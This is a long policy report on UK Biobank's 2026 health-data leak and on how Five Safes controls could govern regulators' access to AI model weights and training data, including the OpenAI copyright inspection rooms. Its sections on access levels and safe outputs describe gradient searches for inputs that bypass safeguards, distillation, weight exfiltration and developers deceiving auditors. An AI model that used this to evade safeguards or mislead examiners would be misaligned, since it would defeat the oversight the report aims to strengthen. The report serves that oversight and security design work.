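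It also believes that nobody bought the data. Alibaba removed the listings after the British and Chinese governments stepped in. But Xianyu carries only the advertisements, and sellers deliver the data by other means, such as cloud storage, so removing a listing doesn't delete existing copies. Sellers also seem to have handed over data at least twice, to a firm working for UK Biobank and to the lead researcher at Beijing Chao-Yang. No sale has come to light, but the committee acknowledges that it relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts and had little opportunity to verify them.

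The committee's report is also too reassuring about identification. UK Biobank knows of no volunteer who has been identified without their cooperation in 14 years, and the report expresses this as fewer than 1 in 500,000. That figure includes only the cases UK Biobank has heard about, and someone who used the records to look up a former wife's diagnoses would have no reason to report it.

### A gap that UK Biobank knew about

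In 2025 UK Biobank agreed with NHS England and the government not to put family doctors' records on the platform until a system for checking outputs was in place. The platform continued to offer diagnoses, questionnaires and blood measurements without such a system. In March 2026 the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking", and added that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

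The main obstacle was scale. UK Biobank estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it decided to build an automated system. Consultants began work on a specification in March 2025, UK Biobank invited bids in February 2026, and it expects to finish the part that makes the decisions between April and June 2027. An automated system may well be right for a service this large. But the board already ranked the loss or publication of data as its highest strategic risk, and UK Biobank could have used a slow manual check until the automated one was ready.

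UK Biobank was already paying a firm to search the internet and the dark web, but its own monitoring did not find the listings. The independent risk expert who advised the committee wrote that UK Biobank might not have known about them without the tip-off.

An airlock also cannot protect copies that researchers took earlier with permission. About 1,500 institutions could download data before August 2024. Around 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute said that UK Biobank data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year. Rocher said an audit of who had deleted what would come too late for those files.

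### Nine recommendations and a slow reopening

The committee made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank says it will carry out all of them. The most urgent is the airlock, where people will check files until the automated system is ready. UK Biobank must also get old copies deleted and audit a sample of institutions chosen by risk. It will commission an outside review of its security, set up its own security team and re-examine how it approves researchers. The committee also recommended research into how easily someone could identify volunteers, particularly with newer AI models.

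Two of the recommendations concern the response. The full board did not hear about the listings until a week after the tip-off. A new standing committee of the board must now hear of such incidents within 24 hours and tell the full board as necessary. Many volunteers learned of the sale from the news. UK Biobank began emailing them on 28 April, five days after the minister's statement, and sent the last letters on 7 May. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 volunteers whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

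The Department of Health and Social Care has since issued its own guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (July 2026), on how it expects organisations to make genomic data available to approved users.

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request and told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen it in the first part of May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, later announced a phased return from September, with no downloads at first and then manual checks on downloads, with limited capacity. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions for each researcher's return. Outside experts must vouch for the platform's security, the public bodies that supply health records must approve, and the researcher's project and institution must have met all their obligations, including deleting old data.

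An outside security firm had cleared the platform by 22 October. In mid-November, UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health-data bodies, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about the "staged reopening", so researchers seem to be about to return or already returning.

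### A failure of the model, or of one control?

UK Biobank records ended up on a shopping site even though the organization checked institutions and researchers before admitting them, trained the researchers, bound their employers by contract and kept the data on its own platform. It also said it followed the Five Safes. A volunteer might reasonably doubt that another secure environment would be any better.

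*Trust without safeguards*, an article from the BMJ Group, argues instead that UK Biobank was an outlier. For more than two decades, other British services have let researchers analyse data in a secure environment and had someone independent review the results before release. medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* is harsher, accusing UK Biobank of telling funders it ran a secure data environment while users downloaded whatever they wanted. The accusation overlooks the block introduced in 2024, although that block turned out to be easy to get around.

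The BMJ Group article has the better argument. UK Biobank's description of how it applied the Five Safes shows that the label guaranteed little. Its "safe setting" was originally a contract with security requirements, and its "safe outputs" control was a review of researchers' publications. The data may have been gone for years before there is a publication to review. Culnane and colleagues warned about this sort of case, in which an organisation adopts the framework without real protection. A trained checker who opened a file with one row per volunteer would almost certainly have refused to release it.

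But the missing airlock doesn't account for everything that went wrong. The committee is too confident when it writes that, once an output check is in place, an incident like this "should no longer be possible". Output checkers mostly look for honest mistakes, but these exporters passed off records as results, so the automated system will have to cope with people who are trying to fool it. The PHG Foundation mentions a limit on exported file size among the new measures. This would make it harder to take all the data at once, but someone could still take it a little at a time.

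An output check also can't stop one person from using another's login. The postgraduate needed only a colleague's credentials to use UK Biobank's platform, but would have needed a badge to enter a US research data center and would have worked there in a room with security cameras. Even with a perfect airlock, an unvetted person could have read the records on screen and photographed some of them.

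People also disagree about how much blame the individuals deserve. Louise Thomas, a professor of metabolic imaging who uses the data, told the Science Media Centre that a few people had behaved appallingly. She thought the recommendations might be stronger than necessary, given that thousands of researchers are honest. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), a Liberal Democrat speaker rejected the idea of "a few bad apples" because the platform had allowed the download. The speaker quoted Murray, who had told the Commons that it was "a legitimate download" by an accredited organisation. Murray's description now looks wrong, since exporting the records broke UK Biobank's rules and the person responsible wasn't registered in two cases. The Lords speaker's point still stands, because a custodian with tens of thousands of users should expect a few to be dishonest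 and design the platform accordingly.

### Why breach counts are hard to compare

Comparing the number of breaches at UK Biobank with the numbers at the US research data centers, the Office for National Statistics and the UK Data Service's Secure Lab could easily mislead, because custodians mean different things by a breach. If a researcher in a US center tells a co-author that wages rose, and the Census Bureau hasn't yet cleared that result, the researcher has broken the rules even if the result is harmless. Until August 2024, UK Biobank researchers could get permission to download volunteers' records. The Census Bureau could therefore record more violations than UK Biobank while losing far less data.

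The number of failures at a single organisation also depends on what one counts. Rocher refers to hundreds of public leaks of UK Biobank data in a year. The Oversight Committee investigated one "Incident" and described four "instances", the fourth involving a Chinese training company that may have misused the data. No volunteer is known to have been identified against their will. All of these figures could be correct, and citing only one could make UK Biobank look either reckless or almost perfect. A fair comparison would also need the number of users and how much data they could access, since a service with 28,000 researchers has more opportunities for trouble than one with 500.

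Counts of misuse include only the cases somebody noticed, so good monitoring can make a custodian's record look worse. UK Biobank would have had three fewer cases to report if one researcher had not sent an email. Logs help only if they are complete and somebody reads them. UK Biobank began reviewing audit logs going back to mid-2024 only after the listings appeared, and the committee warned that the logs might have gaps.

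Independent audits would help, but custodians often rely on self-reporting. Institutions using UK Biobank data confirm once a year that they are complying with their contracts, though the committee's report calls this a "real-time mechanism" for oversight. The committee was not very independent either, although Ewan Birney, a prominent geneticist, praised its report as independent. Its chairman also chairs UK Biobank's audit and information governance committees, and another member chairs the committee that oversees access. UK Biobank's general counsel was both the committee's secretary and one of the executives it interviewed. The committee did hire an outside risk expert and criticise the executives for being slow, but an outside body might have pressed harder on why the platform had run for so long without an airlock.

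An AI developer's claim that nobody had ever stolen its model would have the same weaknesses. A regulator would need to know how the developer looked for theft and whether anyone else had tested those methods.

### What the controls cost

A controlled environment costs money to build and staff. Wellcome committed £20 million in 2019 to set up UK Biobank's platform. The 80 or more people needed for manual checks would add a yearly expense, although with 28,582 researchers that is only about one checker for every 360.

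For researchers, the main drawback of these controls is the wait. According to the Census Bureau's 2026 planning figures, an economist applying to a US center could wait six or seven months from submitting a proposal to opening a file, and then at least six weeks each time she wants results. These are not measured averages, so the typical wait may differ. Output checks are quicker in Britain, though the SACRO project reported in 2023 that they could take more than ten days at some of the busier research environments.

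Some work can't be done inside a secure environment. Thomas, who declared an interest as an imaging researcher, says that people who develop new ways to analyse scans need to work with the images directly. Their models can take months to build and run even on specialised chips, which she says isn't feasible on UK Biobank's platform. UK Biobank had given about 200 institutions exemptions that let them keep using downloaded data, typically until the end of 2026. Thomas expects the imaging work to stop without exemptions, but each exemption leaves another copy of the data outside UK Biobank's control.

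Leaving out a control can disrupt research more than imposing one. When UK Biobank closed the platform, it terminated every analysis that was running. Researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines, conference papers and funded projects, and Thomas said in June that work had "ground to a halt". UK Biobank has extended all projects by six months, which restores researchers' time on the platform but doesn't pay research assistants whose contracts have run out. It also stopped taking applications for new projects and aims to accept them again in late 2026. UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next release in the first half of 2027.

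Nobody has published a total for this disruption, but if one in ten of the 28,582 researchers lost a single month's work, the loss would be about 240 person-years, or three years' work for 80 checkers. The real loss is probably larger, because the closure lasted more than six months. On these figures, hiring the checkers in 2024 would have taken much less working time than the closure wasted.

UK Biobank protected its volunteers by using its power as custodian to shut everyone out. An AI developer hosting a regulator could do the same after a real or suspected leak, and it might release a new model before the regulator regained access. The regulator would therefore need a right to continue its work during a security incident, perhaps at another site.

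Research that never happens is the hardest cost to measure. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's Access Committee, told the Science Media Centre that restricting access delays discoveries and slows progress for patients, and that these costs are rarely visible. UK Biobank cannot count the doctoral students who were put off by the waiting times and chose another subject, though it can count the analyses it cut off on 23 April.

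## How would the Five Safes apply to model weights and training data?

Suppose a regulator sends an examiner to find out whether a developer's new model could help someone make a biological weapon. She asks the model how to grow a dangerous virus, and it refuses. She learns little from the refusal, because the model may be able to answer but have been trained not to. To find out, she needs deeper access to the model, and the more access she has, the more she could learn that the developer wants to keep secret.

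### What an examiner would do

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, found that outside researchers want to do five things with a model: sample its answers, fine-tune it, inspect its internal workings, modify those workings, and study background information such as its training data.

When the examiner samples answers from a language model, the model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one. If she can see the probabilities, she can estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for one to appear. She can also fine-tune the model on a few examples of helpful replies to dangerous questions to test whether it has real knowledge that it had been refusing to share.

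An auditor can inspect a model by reading its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a question to an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model tailors its answers to its users' politics. She could read thousands of conversations and still miss the cases that matter. But if a program can't predict from the activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers that way.

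She may also want gradients, which show how small changes to the model's input or weights would change its answer. A program can use them to search for inputs that get past the safeguards, including strings of gibberish that a person would be unlikely to try.

Finally, she could search the training data for laboratory instructions that the developer's filters missed, and read the code to see how the developer trained the model. The settings for fine-tuning a large model can take weeks or months to find, and the code would give her the ones the developer has already found.

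### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but it doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Work on the model | Information about training data | Time |
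|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Ask questions, including of versions without safety training; read the model's reasoning; switch off safety filters | Topics included and excluded | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | See word probabilities; fine-tune on the examiner's own data | As AL1 | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change activations; use gradients; fine-tune towards any goal the examiner sets | Detailed breakdown of contents and of how the developer chose them | More than 20 working days |

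In practice, evaluators had been getting much less access. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators had about a week of access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that none had yet tried white-box access on a model whose weights were secret. They think developers could offer AL2 now, since it adds little risk beyond what contracts and existing technology can handle.

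Training data gets less attention in this scheme than the model does. The fullest disclosure that Charnock and colleagues mention is "controlled querying of datasets", in which the examiner searches the data without receiving it. A controlled research environment offers this kind of access, but they leave it out of their summary of AL3, which includes only a description of the data. An examiner checking the data for virus protocols would have to trust the developer's description.

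AL3, as they define it, also doesn't require the developer to hand over the weights. The examiner can run any test she likes while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the three levels but uses AL3 more loosely, to mean full access to the weights and training data themselves. A regulator and a developer could therefore agree on "AL3" and later discover that one of them meant running tests on the developer's servers while the other meant handing over the weights.

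### Which kinds of access are riskiest?

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its central matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each of several security risks. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. The table shows the high ratings for the four kinds of access an examiner would use most.

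| Access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Asking questions | Getting around the safeguards |
| Reading internal workings | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Changing internal workings | Tampering with the model; getting around the safeguards; use of the model to cause harm; access that continues after it should have ended |
| Seeing training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods; accidental exposure |

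Changing a model is riskier than reading it, because someone who can alter the weights could plant a hidden fault that affects every later user. A controlled environment can remove much of that risk with little effort by having the examiner work on a separate copy inside it, which the developer never deploys and deletes afterwards.

The ratings are the experts' judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project. More importantly here, the study covered only evaluation companies and independent researchers, and expressly excluded regulators and law enforcement. The matrix therefore covers the harm an examiner might do to a developer, but not how a developer might interfere with an examination. The list of protective measures is similarly one-sided, making the developer solely responsible for every technical control. That is reasonable when the developer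 has invited in a contractor, but a regulator that accepted it would be letting the company under examination run all the equipment.

### A secure room at the developer's site

Casper and colleagues propose that auditors who need unrestricted white-box access work in a secure research environment at the developer's premises. Their precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. On-site auditors could work more flexibly than remote ones, with less risk that someone would copy or reconstruct the model.

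They are less sure that confidentiality agreements would bind auditors as tightly as they bind employees, who have a job to lose. But they point out that developers constantly recruit researchers from one another, so employees may carry more secrets to competitors than auditors do.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader access, in which auditors would interview staff and see model internals, records of computing use, incident reports and meeting minutes. Auditors might work on site or on monitored laptops, and would be liable for leaks. The paper also borrows the "clean team" from company mergers, a group that sees a rival's confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that information could be misused.

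Their most important condition is that the environment should protect the auditor as well as the developer. It should stop secrets from leaking and stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests.

### When the custodian is also the subject

Statistical centers have never needed that second protection, because the Census Bureau doesn't own the factories whose records it guards. But an AI developer that hosted its own examination would run the facility, keep the only copy of the weights and training data, watch the examiner's screen and decide which results could leave.

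The Five Safes were designed to protect records from the researcher. When they are applied to an AI developer, each one needs a second part that protects the researcher's work from the custodian.

### Safe projects

The custom of writing down a project's purpose before it starts would also work well for access to model weights and training data. The examiner's request could state her question, the kind of access she needs, and how long she needs it. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators ask only for the access their work requires, and that developers build environments that make it hard to extract anything more.

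But the law or an independent body has to decide whether to approve the request. The developer can't play the role that the Census Bureau does when it approves an economist's proposal. The request should also leave out the test questions, because they would tell the developer what to prepare for.

Someone with technical expertise will still need to rule on some requests. Casper and colleagues explain that certain calculations combining weights with activations might let someone work out the weights. A regulator might miss this risk, and a developer might exaggerate it. Casper and colleagues want a process for ruling on developers' objections, and Brundage and colleagues want independent mediation quick enough not to delay the audit.

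The regulator can't offer the protection of the statistical-purposes rule, because it may need to act on what it finds. It could still promise to use the material only for the stated investigation. That promise matters most for training data, which contains the words of people who have nothing to do with the dispute. For example, an examiner searching the data for virus protocols has no reason to read a stranger's posts about their divorce.

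### Safe people

Vetting, training, personal accounts and penalties would all apply to people examining model weights and training data. Special Sworn Status is a useful model because it places outsiders under the same criminal penalties as the Bureau's own staff. Such penalties would partly answer Casper and colleagues' doubt about confidentiality agreements. A government body would have to do the vetting, since a developer with a veto could keep out the most capable examiners.

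Examiners at AI developers would carry away a different kind of secret than researchers at data centers do. An examiner who visits several developers may learn how each trains its models, and Charnock and colleagues worry that she could unintentionally pass this knowledge on. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company being audited. They admit that strict rules might leave too few auditors, because few people have the necessary skills.

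The host's staff also need rules, because those who keep the computers running may see the examiner's questions. These staff should belong to a clean team that can't discuss the tests with the people who train the models.

### Safe settings

When developers send out copies of a model, those copies can leak. In February 2023, Meta distributed a model called LLaMA to approved researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. UK Biobank had a similar problem with health records.

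An examiner could work at a terminal that shows results while the files stay on a server. This setup would suit model weights as well as it suits census records, but the server would have to be far better defended because foreign intelligence services may want the weights.

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, sets out a design for buildings that could withstand even the most capable of those services. "Inference" means running a model that has already been trained. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, so that an intruder in one does not automatically reach the others. Data diodes connect some of these parts. They pass data in only one direction, so a line that brings questions in can't carry weights out. For messages that have to cross between parts, the design relies on protocols that engineers have checked by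 mathematical proof.

RAND considers the technology ready to use today but recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the centers would have few connections, fixed software and tight limits on who could enter. Fixed software would be a serious problem for an examiner who wanted to write a new program to investigate an odd answer.

The "Weight Enclaves" in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would suit her better. They are isolated sections of a developer's network, each inside a single building, where staff can run models, fine-tune them and study their internal workings. A limit on outgoing data makes it hard to remove the weights, and anything over the limit has to leave on encrypted physical media under guard. Official American guidance is less advanced. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, is a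 first public draft with basic recommendations.

The enclaves run only authorised software, so somebody has to approve each program the examiner writes. If the developer's staff approve the programs, they read every test before it runs. Casper and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to run on the real one. OpenSAFELY's researchers do the same with invented patient data. This means fewer programs need approval, but the host can still read the final version. An independent reviewer, or software that checks programs against agreed rules without showing them to the developer, would protect the tests better.

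Training data is easier to house than model weights. Searching it requires storage and indexing but not a cluster of AI chips, so an environment like those used for health records could work with few changes.

### Safe data

A statistical office can remove names and towns from a survey without making it useless, but model weights have no equivalent details to remove. If the developer deleted or blurred some of the weights, the examiner would be testing a different model and couldn't be sure that the original had the same faults.

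The examiner often needs more dangerous material than the public gets. To find out the worst a model could do, she has to test a version without safety training or filters. An AI regulator would have to assume, as Ritchie's team did, that the data are always unsafe.

The developer could remove some personal details from training data, but earlier sections showed that this gives little protection. A bigger problem is that whoever prepares the data can also remove the evidence. If the developer deletes ten thousand pages "for privacy", the examiner can't tell whether the virus protocols were among them. She would do better to work with the original data and accept tighter controls on what she can read and take away.

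An auditor also needs some assurance that the developer has not withheld anything relevant. Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing random samples from the developer's logs, comparing its private documents with its public statements, and protecting employees who report omissions. Auditors could also check how the developer used its computing power, since a large unexplained block might mean there is an undisclosed model. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

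Even so, Brundage and colleagues don't think auditors can yet rule out serious deception. They define four levels of assurance and consider the top two, which rely least on the company's own claims, technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

### Safe outputs

An output limit works well against theft of the weights because the file is so large. With a limit of r bytes a day, removing a model with P parameters stored at b bytes each takes P × b ÷ r days. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each occupies a terabyte, or a million megabytes. Removing it at 10 megabytes a day would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years.

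| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 megabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 1 trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | About 274 years |
| Model with 10 billion parameters | 10 gigabytes | About 2.7 years |
| One-page description of a training method | About 3 kilobytes | About 26 seconds |

The limit therefore has to depend on the model's size. At ten megabytes a day, a very large model would lose its value before anyone could finish copying it, but someone could remove a small one while it was still useful. The limit also applies only to the network. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the room still needs searches and locked equipment.

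The last row of the table is the difficult one because the daily allowance would hold more than 3,000 pages of text. A limit low enough to stop a single page from leaving would also stop the examiner's report, and she could still remember the page.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines this problem. Developers can keep weights together on a few servers, but knowledge of how to train a model is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Large secrets are harder to steal because of their size, but the most valuable ideas may lack this protection. Some valuable techniques take only a few sentences to explain. Experts at the study's workshop said that even the attention mechanism, the idea behind today's language models, was compact enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call.

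Stolen weights also do a different kind of damage from a stolen training method. A thief can run the model as soon as they have the weights. Using the method takes chips, data and engineers, but it can be used again in every later model. A foreign company with plenty of those resources might prefer the method to the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main answer is to divide the secrets so that few people know enough to do great harm. One examiner can test the model's knowledge of viruses without knowing how the developer trained it, while a colleague studies the training. This works less well when the regulator wants to trace a dangerous ability to a decision about the training data, because somebody has to see both.

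The model's own answers also pose risks. Ten megabytes a day for a month is about 100,000 pages, and a dishonest examiner could use that much text to help train an imitation of the model, a technique known as distillation. Some answers are dangerous in themselves, because if the model does explain how to grow the virus, the transcript kept as evidence will contain the instructions.

An output checker in a statistical center looks for small counts and dominant firms. For an AI model, the checker would look for pieces of the weights, details of training methods, working ways to bypass the safeguards, and hazardous instructions. For results from the training data, the checker would also look for personal information and long passages of copyrighted text. Few of these checks can be reduced to a numerical rule, such as a minimum count of ten, so most require judgement, and the developer's employees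 shouldn't be the ones making it.

It would help to separate results for the regulator from results for the public, a distinction that Bailie and Gong noticed is missing from the Five Safes. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing full audit reports with company boards and sometimes regulators, and publishing a summary. The examiner's full findings could therefore go over a secure line to the regulator's office, and the developer could object only to the published version. The regulator would then hold a report containing some secrets, but not the model itself.

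### Who should host the examination?

Much of this depends on who runs the environment. The table compares four possible hosts by what each would let people do. The developer keeps its own copy of the weights in every case.

| Host | Who else could copy the weights? | Who could watch the tests? | Who could alter the model or the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The examiner, if the controls fail | The developer | The developer |
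| Regulator | The regulator's staff, or an intruder | The regulator | The regulator |
| Third party | The third party's staff, or an intruder | The third party | The third party |
| Sealed hardware | Nobody, if the seal holds | Only the examiner, if the seal holds | Nobody without detection, if the seal holds |

Hosting by the developer creates no new copy of the weights and is probably the quickest to arrange, because the computers are already there. It is also the least independent option. An accredited room, a clean team and an outside output checker would all help, but the developer would still own the machines.

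If the regulator hosts the model, the tests stay secret and the developer can't interrupt them. But the regulator then takes on the risks and costs of custody, and the developer has to trust the regulator not to leak the model or misreport the results.

A third party, such as a university or an accredited company, has less reason to cheat than either side. But it still holds a copy of the weights, and it becomes an especially attractive target for thieves if it serves several developers. Its independence also depends on who pays it. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries.

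Running the model inside a hardware enclave would replace some of this trust with engineering, because the enclave hides the weights from whoever operates the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, in a paper on confidential inference, treat protecting the model and protecting the data users send to it as separate problems. An examination needs both protections, since the developer wants to hide the weights and the examiner wants to hide her questions. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, describes an arrangement in which the developer alone controls the weights on a customer's premises, while the customer controls the inputs, where the answers go and what the system records. If the regulator took the customer's place, it could test a model on its own premises without being able to copy it.

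The phrase "if the seal holds" appears three times in the table because the whole arrangement depends on the seal. A later section covers the trials so far. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that a simple device built only to protect weights might be easier to verify than an ordinary AI chip, but says that such hardware is not a complete solution on its own.

None of the four hosts can be sure of receiving the right model, because the developer supplies the weights and could supply a safer version than the one it sells. Attestation can prove that the file didn't change after it arrived. But the regulator needs evidence from the developer's live service, which is outside the room, to show that the file is the model the public is using.

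## Has AI training data been examined without being handed over?

Outsiders have searched AI training data without receiving a copy of it in several court cases and at least one voluntary trial. The court cases are the closest precedent for inspection by a regulator, because the developers had not invited the inspectors and could lose a lot of money if the inspectors found something.

### The room in San Francisco

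In September 2024, a group of authors including Sarah Silverman, Paul Tremblay and Ta-Nehisi Coates agreed with OpenAI on how their representatives could inspect its training data. The authors were suing the company for training ChatGPT on their books without permission, and they needed to find out which books it had used. According to the news site Futurism, OpenAI had never let an outside party see this data.

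The inspectors would go to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, show identification, sign a visitors' log and a non-disclosure agreement, and work on a computer with no internet or network connection. Agarwal (2024), in *OpenAI Data is to be Inspected in Copyright Cases Following Lawsuits*, adds that they could not bring in phones, cameras or computers. They could type notes on a machine in the room and move them to another device at the end of the day while OpenAI's representatives watched, but could not copy training data into the notes. A federal magistrate judge adopted the inspection agreement, as Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported on 1 October.

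Three days later, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved similar terms for the *New York Times* and the *Daily News*, which were also suing OpenAI. Under the *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024), the laptop in the inspection room could connect only to a host computer that held the data. With notice, the inspectors could leave a search running day and night.

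Inspectors could write down file names, file sizes and the number of matches. A lawyer could leave with a note that a certain file contained 4,000 *Times* articles, for example, but not with the text of any of them. To get text for a court filing, inspectors had to save the extract in a folder called "Print Request", with its file name and line numbers. OpenAI then had seven business days to supply a copy or object that the request was excessive or unjustified. If the two sides could not agree, the inspectors could ask a judge to decide.

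This folder served as an airlock, with the developer as output checker. The right to go to a judge made the arrangement tolerable, because without it the company under inspection would have made the final decision on which evidence could leave.

The inspectors also had some privacy. OpenAI could watch them only from outside the room, and only to prevent copying, and it had to provide an unmonitored room nearby with internet access. But the inspectors ran their searches on OpenAI's machines and needed its approval for any extra software, and the protocol did not prohibit the company from logging their searches.

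Other developers have agreed to much the same rules. A *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) for Microsoft's data also specifies a secure room and a secured laptop. Anthropic and a group of authors proposed a similar protocol in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection Protocol* (2025), which adds that Anthropic's lawyers should not read the inspectors' notes.

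### How the inspections went

OpenAI gave the news publishers two virtual machines, which are simulated computers run on a larger one. The publishers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching the training data from 1 November 2024, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence in NY Times Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). They told the court they had faced nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also said OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they sent in advance and had shut down searches still running.

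In November they reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased all their programs and search results from one of the machines. Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, put the loss at a week's worth of results. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI disputes this account. It says the *Times* had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the *Times* should not have been storing its searches. OpenAI says no data was lost and the *Times* only had to run the searches again.

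The two sides disagree about who was to blame, but in both accounts the inspectors were working on a machine that the developer's staff could alter, and a change to that machine disrupted their work. A regulator would need storage that the developer cannot alter.

The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run on their behalf. They had begun by searching the data themselves, so this change gave OpenAI more control over what they could find out.

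The publishers and OpenAI also disagreed over computing costs, although that dispute concerned ChatGPT's conversation logs, not its training data. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI objected, partly because each additional record would need more computing and engineering, and the sample was reduced to 20 million.

By 2026 the main dispute was over whether the publishers had needed to search the training data. In September 2024 OpenAI had told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently, and that a search would take either side a very long time. The judge ordered the inspection on that understanding. In a July 2026 motion, the publishers alleged that OpenAI had already searched the data for their articles (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say it did not hand over the results until nine months after telling the court that it couldn't do such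 searches. They want OpenAI to pay for the time they spent in the inspection room, among other penalties.

OpenAI's spokesperson called these "blatantly false allegations" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In August the company told the court that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*). Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the publishers rely on testimony that an OpenAI employee gave in April 2026, and the public version of their motion blacks out most of it. The judge had ordered that testimony after finding that the employee came unprepared to an earlier session and that OpenAI had wrongly blocked answers to relevant questions.

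Whatever the judge decides, the dispute suggests that a regulator should make the developer state under oath which searches it has already run before anyone travels to San Francisco.

The case is still going on. In 2025, a judicial panel combined many of the lawsuits against OpenAI, including those of the *Times* and Silverman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). Briefs asking the judge to decide issues without a trial were due on 4 September 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues stipulated sealing order as briefing for summary judgment commences* (2026). OpenAI's list of developments in the case runs to the end of October and includes no ruling on the penalties, though a company might leave out a ruling against it. The *Times* has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against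 AI companies, including one against Perplexity.

Most of what the inspectors found is secret because the protocol makes even their notes highly confidential. They could certainly show that a particular work was in a particular file, which is often what a copyright case needs, but showing that something is absent is much harder.

### A judge orders a copy

The authors who had agreed to use the San Francisco room later got a copy of some of the data. In January 2025 a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to give their lawyers the entire "English Colang" dataset, which it had used to train GPT-4. The law firm Debevoise describes the order in *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce Training Data* (2025).

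OpenAI had offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more. It argued that producing everything would be a burden and would put the data on a less secure system. The authors replied that the partial set would not reveal every infringement. A short story, or a book stored as separate chapters, could indeed fall below the limit. The judge sided with the authors but told both sides to file, under seal, a new security plan for the copy.

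Courts have not settled on one approach. In a case against Meta, the judge let authors find out whether their books were in the data used to fine-tune its Llama models, but refused to make Meta hand over the raw data because there was too much of it. A regulator could still use the possibility of a court order as leverage, since a developer that may have to hand over a copy has a good reason to make the inspection room work.

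### Sending a search to the data

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried a different method with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying private data. EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted a training dataset that the outside evaluator could not see. The evaluator wanted to know whether the dataset contained information about three biological agents that stood in for more dangerous ones: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

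The steps were much like those on OpenSAFELY, the British platform for doctors' records. The evaluator wrote a search program, tested it on mock data and submitted it to EleutherAI. EleutherAI approved the program, ran it on the real data, inspected the results and released only a summary.

The program scored each document for each search term, using a standard method called TF-IDF. If a word appears f times in a document, and n of the N documents in the collection contain it, its score in that document is basically f × log(N ÷ n). A word that appears in every document scores zero, because log(1) is zero, while a rare word used repeatedly scores highly.

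The dataset had more than 200,000 documents, most of them ordinary web pages. The UK AI Safety Institute had supplied a collection with a lot of material about the three agents, so EleutherAI knew which documents the search should find.

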